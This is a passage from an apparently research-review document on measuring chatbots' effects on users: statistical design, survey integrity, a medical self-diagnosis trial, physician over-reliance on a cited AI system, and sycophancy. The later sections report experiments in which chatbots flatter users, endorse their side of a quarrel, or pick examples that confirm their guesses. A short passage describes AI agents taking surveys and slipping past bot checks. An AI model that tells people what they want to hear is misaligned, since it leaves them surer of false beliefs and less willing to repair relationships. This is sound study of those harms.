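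The last row describes a chatbot that doubles the rate of a rare harm, which ordinary experiments are too small to detect. Effects within subgroups are nearly as hard to detect, and researchers have to recruit specifically for small subgroups, such as people with a history of psychosis. Looking through many subgroups afterwards is no substitute, because at the 5 per cent level one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance even if the chatbot has no effect.

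A small study that finds no difference between groups is also weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. Suppose a study has 960 people in each group, and 30 per cent of each group take a bad loan. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, still runs from about four percentage points lower with the chatbot to four points higher. Reporting "no effect" would hide the possibility that the chatbot leads an extra one in 25 users to take a bad loan.

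Asking for answers on a scale instead of a yes or no reduces the number of participants needed, because each answer carries more information. Measuring beliefs before participants use the chatbot also helps. If the first answer has a correlation of 0.7 with the second, adjusting for it roughly halves the number needed.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends the stricter 0.5 per cent level for new claims, on the grounds that false alarms in a young field set bad precedents. It also asks researchers to name their subgroups in advance and plan the sample around them, and offers a template for wording results. For the loan study, the result could read: "Among US adults, access to this chatbot raised the share taking the loan by six percentage points (95 per cent interval: 2 to 10) after one conversation, compared with deciding unaided." Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines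 improves research, but a claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes beyond what the experiment showed.

### When people keep using the system

Someone who uses a chatbot every day may learn when to trust it, stop checking its answers, or get out of practice at working without it. A study of a single conversation can't detect these changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four quantities to estimate, called *estimands*, that distinguish them. Their main example is a doctor seeing a series of patients, with or without a recommendation from software.

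Suppose a trial measures how often doctors decide correctly on their twentieth patient. In this invented example, doctors who have never had the software are right 70 per cent of the time. The figure is 78 per cent for those who first get it with that patient, 74 per cent for those who have had it from the start, and 66 per cent for those who had it for the first 19 patients and then lost it.

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
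|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use now, against never | 78 − 70 = +8 points |
| Habituation | Use from the start, against first use now | 74 − 78 = −4 points |
| Global | Use from the start, against never | 74 − 70 = +4 points |
| Skilling | Use until now and then none, against never | 66 − 70 = −4 points |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that measured only the global effect would show a modest benefit, but not that the software used to help twice as much or that the doctors now do worse without it than if they had never had it.

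To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some people always have the tool, some never do, some receive it at staggered times, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered times. This leaves few participants on each schedule. In simulations where people relied on the tool more and more, the design outperformed a simpler one, which randomly assigned the tool for each decision, only when the study had enough decision-makers. It needed about 175 if past exposure mattered a lot and about 3,700 if it mattered little.

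In the coin-toss design, everyone has used the tool for some earlier decisions, so their unassisted decisions don't show how they would decide if they had never had it. Adding participants doesn't fix this. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also alternated between chatting and deciding alone. If an early chat taught them to look for counterarguments, their later solo decisions would improve too, and the study would underestimate the effect of chatting. The ten tasks varied widely, so this is less of a concern than it would be with ten similar diagnoses.

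Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with repeated exposure. Their method assumes a fixed tool that gives a single recommendation, and they say it does not cover large language models, partly because a chatbot may also adapt to its user. The four comparisons still make sense for a chatbot, but the mathematics for that case has yet to be worked out.

### Are paid participants like real users?

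Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and change their behavior to match, a problem known as demand effects. Researchers can give a true but broad cover story and ask at the end what people thought the study was about. They can also keep each participant in one condition, as in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), so that nobody can compare versions and work out what differs. Dropping the people who guess correctly can make the groups less comparable. If a pushy chatbot makes the purpose obvious, only the chatbot group loses its most alert members.

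The worry that participants will guess the hypothesis and act on it may be exaggerated. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects. It's less clear that this holds when a chatbot has spent seven minutes asking someone to sign a petition. Having the control group also chat with an AI removes the part of the problem that comes from knowing the study is about AI.

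Most of these experiments recruit participants through Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys. Conlon and Schwardmann matched their sample to the US population by gender, race and age, yet 58.7 per cent of participants had a four-year degree, compared with 33.6 per cent of American adults. Randomisation keeps the comparison within such a sample fair, because both groups are equally well educated, but the result may not hold for people with less schooling or for someone who turns to a chatbot in distress.

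A newer objection is that participants may be using AI to answer. Westwood (2025) warned of this in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that such warnings overstate the danger and conflate different risks, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

In October 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues published direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers and matched them to 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had supplied or shaped an answer in 1 per cent of the submissions, and this rate did not detectably rise in over three years. About two thirds of the workers had used ChatGPT this way at least once, but 5 per cent of them accounted for 64 per cent of the cases.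 The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the team couldn't see, or lower, because the team studied only people who used ChatGPT every week.

Where people sign up greatly affects how many of them use AI to help them answer. In surveys of 250 people in total, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found AI-assisted answers from under 10 per cent of participants on Prolific but over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Asking people not to use AI and blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data.

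Participants' use of AI can shrink or inflate a measured effect. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI help on 10 per cent of answers shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which help on 4.4 per cent inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. Chatbot studies are especially vulnerable because a control participant who secretly asks a chatbot has received the treatment. If a fifth of the no-chatbot group in the loan study did so, and the advice affected them as it did the chatbot group, their loan rate would rise from 30 to 31.2 per cent. The measured effect would fall from 6 percentage points to 4.8, and detecting it would take about 1,500 people per group instead of 960. At the 1 per cent rate on Prolific, the reduction in the effect would be negligible.

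Software that completes a whole study without a human is a separate threat. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that such agents make up at most 1 per cent of respondents on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the researchers behind a study with the same message are Prolific employees, and quotes an outside expert who called the work "rigorous". But the price of cheating is falling. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents each take a survey 40 times. The cheapest ran on a single well-equipped computer for the cost of the electricity, while human participants had earned £0.75 for the same survey. Every agent failed at least one bot-detection check, but no check caught them all. The most revealing evidence was what the agents wrote in their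 own words. This is somewhat reassuring for dyadic studies, because every participant has to write to the chatbot and so leaves plenty of text to examine.

Ordinary dropout can distort results more than bots can. If people irritated by a chatbot leave the study, those who remain will seem unusually receptive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 4.0 and 2.9 per cent of participants left after being assigned to a group, and the rate did not differ detectably between models or persuasion strategies. Even dropout this low could matter when an effect is small. Suppose 4 per cent of each group in the loan study dropped out. If all the missing chatbot users had refused the loan and all the missing control participants had taken it, the true effect would be 1.8 points rather than 6. In the opposite case, it would be 9.8. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how far the missing people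 could shift the result.

### Low stakes and the limits of consent

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that signing a petition takes little effort. Their participants were also paid to be attentive, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily get the same engagement outside a paid survey. Low stakes could bias the results in either direction, because people whose health is at risk might resist a chatbot's advice more firmly, or they might be frightened and follow it more readily. A study with small sums of money at stake can establish that a mechanism exists and compare two chatbots, but it can't predict how many people will lose their savings.

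Ethics limits how high the stakes in an experiment can be. Akbulut and colleagues write that it is not defensible to induce real harm in an experiment. They invented the investment funds and food supplements that their chatbot promoted, and treated a changed choice as a stand-in for harm. The experiment can't test whether the same people would buy a real supplement with real side effects. Consent doesn't fully solve the problem, because warning people that a chatbot will try to manipulate them changes how they read its messages. Hackenburg and colleagues used chatbots that concealed their aim, and debriefed participants only after the signatures had gone to the campaigns.

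Within these limits, researchers can stop a conversation that goes badly, exclude people who are at risk, or randomly give some users of an existing chatbot a safer version, so that the experiment reduces exposure to harm. Excluding people limits the study, because the people an ethics board most wants to protect are often the ones it is about. For cases such as teenagers' attachment to AI companions, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest simulated users as a possible replacement for human participants, but they warn that simulations have misrepresented marginalised groups and made their members seem more alike than they are.

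## Why do people with a capable chatbot do worse than the chatbot alone?

In a study led from the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues used ten written medical scenarios to test whether chatbots help members of the public work out what is wrong and where to seek care. When given the full text of a scenario, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their answers, a lower rate than that of a control group without a chatbot.

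### The Oxford medical trial

Three doctors wrote the scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a GP (family doctor), urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Their combined lists became the answer key for the diagnosis.

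In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Every scenario also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history in more detail than the decision required, so participants had to work out which facts mattered, as real patients do.

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific between 21 August and 14 October 2024. They randomly assigned 340 to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 343 to Meta's Llama 3 and 314 to Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The other 301 formed the control group and could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, and every group produced 600 answers. Each answer gave a course of action and listed all the conditions the participant considered relevant.

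The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that the chatbot users had (95 per cent interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47 per cent of the control group's would be. The control group was also more likely to name a "red flag" condition, one of the more serious possibilities on the doctors' lists.

The chatbots had less effect on the course of action people chose. On their own, the chatbots chose the right course in 56.3 per cent of cases. Their users chose it in fewer than 44.2 per cent, and were not detectably different from the control group. Across all four groups, 43.0 per cent of answers were right, and people tended to choose something less urgent than the doctors had. With 600 answers per group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of five percentage points in either direction. The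 chatbots therefore left people with a poorer idea of what might be wrong, but did not measurably change where they would have gone for care.

### Where the right answer got lost

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
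| The user names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost between the scenario and the chatbot's replies, and at least 34 more between those replies and the user's answer. The second figure is a net loss, because some users may have named a condition that the chatbot never mentioned.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Several users mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could suggest. One user seems to have held back information on purpose to check the chatbot's suggestions against it.

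The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, which would not be much use to someone in Britain.

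Small differences in wording could greatly change a chatbot's advice. A Reuters story in Newsmax, *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), describes two participants with the same scenario, a bleed on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever" and was correctly told to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible" and was told to lie down in a darkened room. Doctors treat a "worst ever" headache as a warning sign, but a layperson has no particular reason to choose that phrase.

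Even when a chatbot suggested the right condition, users often failed to pick it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7 per cent of these were correct. Choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34 per cent of the time, so users' own judgement added little. Asked to explain their choice, one participant wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

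The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the chatbots and their users. An answer counted as right if any condition it listed matched the answer key, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that lists several conditions has more chances to be right than a person who names one. This is less of a problem when comparing chatbot users with the control group, because both answered the same question in the same form. It is less clear why the control group did better, because the transcripts cover only the people who used a chatbot.

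Participants were also describing somebody else's symptoms, so they couldn't answer a chatbot's question if the text they were given didn't cover it. But that text set out the symptoms in clear sentences, which nobody does for a real patient, so it's hard to guess whether real patients would do better or worse. The team used the models through APIs, and the results might differ in a product such as ChatGPT.

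Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

### Has the gap narrowed?

All three models are now obsolete. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* cites an OpenAI spokesperson who said that newer models answer health questions much better and make fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. A GP who co-authored the trial responded to this kind of objection in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, arguing that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. Both could be right, because people can still give incomplete information to a model that knows more medicine.

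Tests of newer models without users show good but uneven performance. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six models judged how urgently the patients in 60 written cases needed care, and 81.8 per cent of their answers fell within the accepted range. That figure isn't comparable with the 56.3 per cent in the Oxford trial, where an answer had to match the doctors' choice exactly. On four clear emergencies, the share of answers recommending something less urgent than immediate emergency care ranged from 16.7 to 50.0 per cent, depending on how the researchers presented the case.

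The best evidence of progress concerns the first loss, the symptoms that users leave out. In *SymptomAI*, a Google study, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 Fitbit app users describe their own symptoms to a chatbot running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a somewhat newer model than those in the Oxford trial. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used questions that doctors learn to ask in training, and two used questions the model chose.

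The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included one that the user had received from a health professional. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.6 per cent more accurate than the user-led one. The versions that asked the doctors' questions were right 77.5 per cent of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage of interviewing fits the Oxford transcripts, where users often supplied a missing symptom once they had a reason to mention it. However, some of the Fitbit users already knew their diagnosis when they began, which may have shaped how they described their symptoms.

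Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, the larger loss began roughly when users had to draw conclusions from what the chatbot told them. A better interview puts the right condition on the list more often, but the user still has to recognise it.

A second Google trial did survey users, but only about how they felt. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Of the respondents who used a chatbot that followed a set sequence, from gathering background to drawing up questions for the doctor, 73.8 per cent felt prepared, compared with 57.0 per cent of those who used a plain chatbot on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Doctors who read the conversations also rated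 the structured version as more thorough. But the doctors' and patients' ratings of the same conversations did not correlate significantly, so feeling well prepared may be a poor guide to the quality of the preparation. The trial had no group that prepared without a chatbot, so it does not show whether either version works better than a search engine or a list on paper.

A trial much closer to the Oxford design ended in China in July 2025. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people. According to a summary by Veeva, a company that lists clinical trials, it compares people using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with DeepSeek alone, and with doctors. Its results do not appear to be public yet. No one seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with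 2026 models either, so it remains unknown whether the overall gap has narrowed.

People who know more medicine can gain a lot from a chatbot, so the gap is not inevitable. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model identified the correct diagnosis in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. On one rare disease, the figures were 85.3 per cent and zero. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can tell whether a suggested disease fits those symptoms, the two steps at which the Oxford participants failed.

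Training alone doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small pilot trial in which teams of students treated simulated injuries. Teams with a language model were neither faster nor more accurate than teams without one. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer, while teams without it generally did better. Observers noted badly worded questions and team members who stopped talking while they read the replies. They also saw teams let the model decide, which is a different problem from failing to notice good advice.

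### When the advice is wrong

Counting how often people follow an AI system's advice can't reveal overreliance, because following is the right thing to do when the advice is good. Researchers therefore look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right, and calculate two rates:

- *relative AI reliance*, the share of correct advice that people adopt when their own first answer was wrong;
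- *relative self-reliance*, the share of wrong advice that people resist when their own first answer was right.

Ideally, AI reliance and self-reliance would both be 100 per cent. Someone who copies every answer scores 100 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer from CORA, a system that looks up and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Before giving a final answer, the physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. Nobody told them that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

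Their accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent. The published counts show where that gain came from, though the first and last rows had to be calculated by subtraction.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
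| All | | 736 | 608 |

Relative AI reliance was 64.3 per cent (110 of 171), and relative self-reliance was 64.6 per cent (31 of 48). The physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent. If they had switched to CORA's answer 64 per cent of the time regardless of its quality, they would have resisted only about 36 per cent of the wrong advice.

CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying every answer. They would have lost the 31 right answers they kept when CORA's advice was wrong, but gained the 61 correct suggestions they rejected and the six cases in which they abandoned a right answer that CORA shared. Most of the shortfall came from rejecting good advice, as in the Oxford trial. Copying is still a poor policy for a clinic, because the trial used only questions for which CORA had found enough evidence,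 which makes it look more accurate than it would be in general, and because an error introduced by the software may harm a patient more than a missed improvement.

The citations mattered more than either average suggests.

| | No citation judged to support CORA's answer | At least one judged to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

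Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it. The citations may have made some errors harder to catch, although they are supposed to help readers find them.

That conclusion rests on 23 decisions, and the 95 per cent interval for the 34.8 per cent runs from 17 to 53 per cent. The researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. Physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who were already starting to accept it may have judged the cited passage more favourably. The change of mind may therefore have partly caused the favourable judgement. An experiment that randomly paired right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and missing citations could test whether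 the citations themselves change physicians' minds. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the overall gain may have come from reconsideration alone.

### An older pattern

Before most research on chatbots, studies of other AI systems had found that people with AI help often do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, while combinations tended to do better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Combinations also tended to gain when the human was better than the AI and to lose when the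 AI was better.

The physician study fits this pattern closely, as the assisted physicians scored between their unaided score and CORA's. The Oxford participants did worse than the pattern predicts, because they were worse at naming conditions than people who had no chatbot. One likely reason is that many earlier experiments gave the AI the whole case and showed participants its recommendation, whereas members of the public who use a chatbot have to describe the case themselves and find the recommendation in a conversation. They can lose information at both steps, which a study that only displays the AI's answer wouldn't detect.

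### Friendly delivery

Users can judge advice by its manner as well as its content. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a more conversational chatbot makes people more likely to believe false information. A Penn State University news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), describes the experiment. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list, received an answer containing false information and rated the assistant's credibility.

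The study varied both the chatbot's style, which was either highly conversational or less so, and how participants could check the answer. Some participants saw only a small icon warning of possible errors, some had to click a verification button to continue, some could click it if they wished, and some had no way to check.

People found information more credible when it was presented in a more conversational style. This was true even of absurd information, such as the false claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers think a conversational style weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and human judgement.

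The warning icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a verification button, and nearly half of the people who had the choice clicked it. People who already had doubts were probably more likely to click the optional button, so the required button gives a fairer test of whether checking causes scepticism. Participants picked their question from a list and rated the answer after a single exchange, so the experiment is better evidence about first impressions than about treatment decisions.

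A conversational style is different from sycophancy, because a chatbot can deliver unwelcome news in a friendly tone.

### Learning when to trust it

Overreliance would matter less if people quickly learned from an AI system's mistakes. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 trials, ten each on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In every trial, participants saw the AI's answer and decided whether to use it. They then learned whether it was correct and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

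The researchers compared these estimates with a standard statistical rule for learning from successes and failures. After *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, the rule gives an expected accuracy of:

*p* = (*S* × *p₀* + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Here *p₀* is the person's starting estimate and *S* is how firmly they hold it, measured as a number of imaginary earlier trials. If someone starts at 70 per cent with an *S* of 10 and the AI gets its first answer wrong, their new estimate should be 7 ÷ 11, or about 64 per cent.

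On average, people changed their estimates by about half as much as the rule required (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would be a perfect match). In the example, their estimate would drop by about three points instead of six. But few people made half-sized adjustments. After 67.3 per cent of trials, they did not change their estimate at all. When they did change it, they moved it nearly as far as the rule required, with a slope of 0.949. This second slope somewhat overstates how well people responded, because it excludes every trial after which they made no change.

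Stronger evidence might be enough to prevent overreliance if everyone slightly underreacted to each error. But if users don't seem to register most errors at all, a designer may first have to get them to do so, for instance by showing a running tally of how often the AI has been right. Surprise seems to help, since people were much more likely to change an estimate when the result differed sharply from what they expected.

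Biswas and colleagues point out that people may change their minds without changing their estimate, because they round their answers, tire of moving a slider or don't bother to report a small shift. Still, participants who never changed their estimate ended up less accurate than the others. At the start of a task, both groups' estimates were off by about the same amount. The average error stayed at 29.5 percentage points for those who never changed their estimate, while the other participants reduced theirs to 21.1.

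The experiment also made learning unusually easy, because participants found out immediately whether each answer was correct. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may not find out for days, or at all.

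## Does a chatbot that agrees with its user distort beliefs and choices?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. People are slow to learn which of a chatbot's answers to trust, and they may never learn if the chatbot picks its evidence to suit them. Batista and Griffiths designed a number puzzle to test a mathematical argument that true but hand-picked examples make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

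### How a careful reasoner goes wrong

The argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose a user is deciding between a false hypothesis, *H*, and the truth, *T*. After seeing some evidence *d*, the user's belief in *H* should be:

*p*(*H* | *d*) = *p*(*d* | *H*) × *p*(*H*) ÷ [*p*(*d* | *H*) × *p*(*H*) + *p*(*d* | *T*) × *p*(*T*)]

Here *p*(*H*) is how strongly the user believes *H* before seeing the evidence *d*, and *p*(*d* | *H*) is how likely *d* would be if *H* were true.

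Suppose a user assigns probability 0.60 to *H* and 0.40 to *T*, and asks a chatbot for an example. The example shows a certain sign with probability 0.8 if *H* is true and 0.4 if *T* is true. If the sign appears, the user's belief in *H* rises to 0.48 ÷ 0.64, or 0.75. If it doesn't, the belief falls to 0.12 ÷ 0.36, or 0.33. The user's average updated belief depends on where the example came from.

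| Source of the example | Chance that the sign appears | Expected belief in *H* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.4 | (0.4 × 0.75) + (0.6 × 0.33) = 0.50 |
| A chatbot that suits its example to *H* | 0.8 | (0.8 × 0.75) + (0.2 × 0.33) = 0.67 |

The user does the same correct arithmetic in both rows, but the gap between the resulting beliefs widens quickly with more examples. Ten examples from reality would typically include four with the sign, which would lower the user's belief in *H* to 0.03. Ten examples suited to *H* would typically include eight with the sign, which would raise it to 0.98.

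The user's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples come from reality. Someone who knew that they were made to fit *H* would realise that the sign was equally likely to appear whichever hypothesis was true, and would stay at 0.60. A user who only suspects this, and gives it even odds, will still move up to 0.62 on average after one example if the suspicion is correct. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models longer conversations and finds that an ideal reasoner can still spiral into a false belief after learning that the chatbot may be sycophantic, or when the chatbot never states a falsehood.

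Batista and Griffiths also prove that these conversations bring a population of users no nearer the truth. They assume that each user proposes a hypothesis, *h\**, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and then receives an example drawn from *p*(*d* | *h\**). Averaged over users and examples, the belief in any hypothesis *h* is then:

Σ*d* [ *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) ÷ Σ*h′* *p*(*d* | *h′*) × *p*(*h′*) ] × Σ*h\** *p*(*d* | *h\**) × *p*(*h\**)

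The sum in the denominator and the sum at the end run over the same hypotheses, so they cancel. That leaves *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*), summed over every possible example, which equals *p*(*h*), the belief users started with.

With the same numbers, 60 of 100 users propose *H*, and their belief in it rises to 0.67 on average. The other 40 propose *T*, so their examples happen to match reality, and their belief in *H* falls to 0.50. Users in both groups tend to grow surer of their guess, whether or not it is right, while the average belief in *H* across all 100 stays at 0.60.

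### What happened in the number puzzle

To see whether real people behave this way, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 participants on Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence of numbers, wrote their guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. Four versions differed in how they chose the sequences after the first.

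| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Participants who used the default chatbot did about as badly at finding the rule as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, and they also became more confident. Five times as many people found the rule when they were given random examples. That gap of 23.6 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5.7-point difference between confirming and contradicting the guess could be.

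Random examples worked better than examples chosen to prove the participant wrong, possibly because a random sequence may also decrease. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but not "even numbers in increasing order", while a decreasing sequence rules out both.

The fifth version of the chatbot had instructions to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, but none about which examples to choose. In this version, 11.8 per cent of users found the rule, so praise did not noticeably add to the harm done by the default chatbot's choice of examples.

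Participants who saw random sequences were more likely to leave before the final confidence rating, which is missing for 16.1 per cent of them, compared with 1.8 per cent of those whose examples fitted their guess. These departures can't explain the difference in confidence, because even if everyone who left had stayed as confident as they were at the start, the average drop would still be about 48 points.

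The puzzle is close to a worst case in one respect, because the chatbot was the participants' only source of evidence. They knew nothing about the rule beforehand and couldn't test their own sequences. Outside the laboratory, people usually know something about their problem, and a chatbot may tell them something new even while agreeing with them.

### Advice about a real quarrel

Much of the advice people seek from chatbots can't be checked against a correct answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied arguments between people. They first measured how readily 11 models take the user's side. One source was a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The team picked 2,000 posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong, and the models endorsed the writer's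 behaviour in 51 per cent of cases on average.

In the main experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a conflict from their life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. A computer assigned each participant to a chatbot that endorsed their actions or to one that disapproved. The endorsing chatbot took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

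On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues report these differences as a 25 per cent rise and a 10 per cent fall, but the points are easier to interpret because a percentage of a scale that starts at 1 has no clear meaning.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. People may find it easier to change their minds about a quarrel that isn't theirs. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had received an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received a critical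 one.

The effect on these judgements did not detectably differ between warm, human-sounding replies and neutral, machine-like ones. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not detectably weaken its influence. Replies that endorsed the user were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which suggests that participants were responding to what the chatbot left out as well as to its approval.

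### Agreement compared with what?

The experiment compared approval with disapproval, so either could have caused the difference. The endorsing chatbot may have made people self-righteous, or the critical one may have made them contrite while the endorsing one had no effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

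It is also unclear whether participants were mistaken to feel more in the right. A crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but there was no such judgment of participants' own quarrels. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts. Some participants may have been right, in which case the critical chatbot gave the worse advice.

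*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later project by an overlapping team, did include a neutral chatbot. One model call wrote each neutral reply, and a second removed any leftover validation. In an experiment with 1,099 people, the team found that after one conversation about a conflict, users of a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

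This result weakens the case that approval alone causes the harm. It doesn't overturn the *Science* paper, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, and a person can understand the other side and still refuse to apologise.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The study asked 1,364 Americans to discuss personal dilemmas with a chatbot in 12 sessions, or to do without one. The sycophantic chatbot's users spent no less time with others, and their intellectual humility did not differ detectably. Satisfaction was one of several exploratory measures, so the result needs to be replicated.

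### Thirty decisions and a no-chat control

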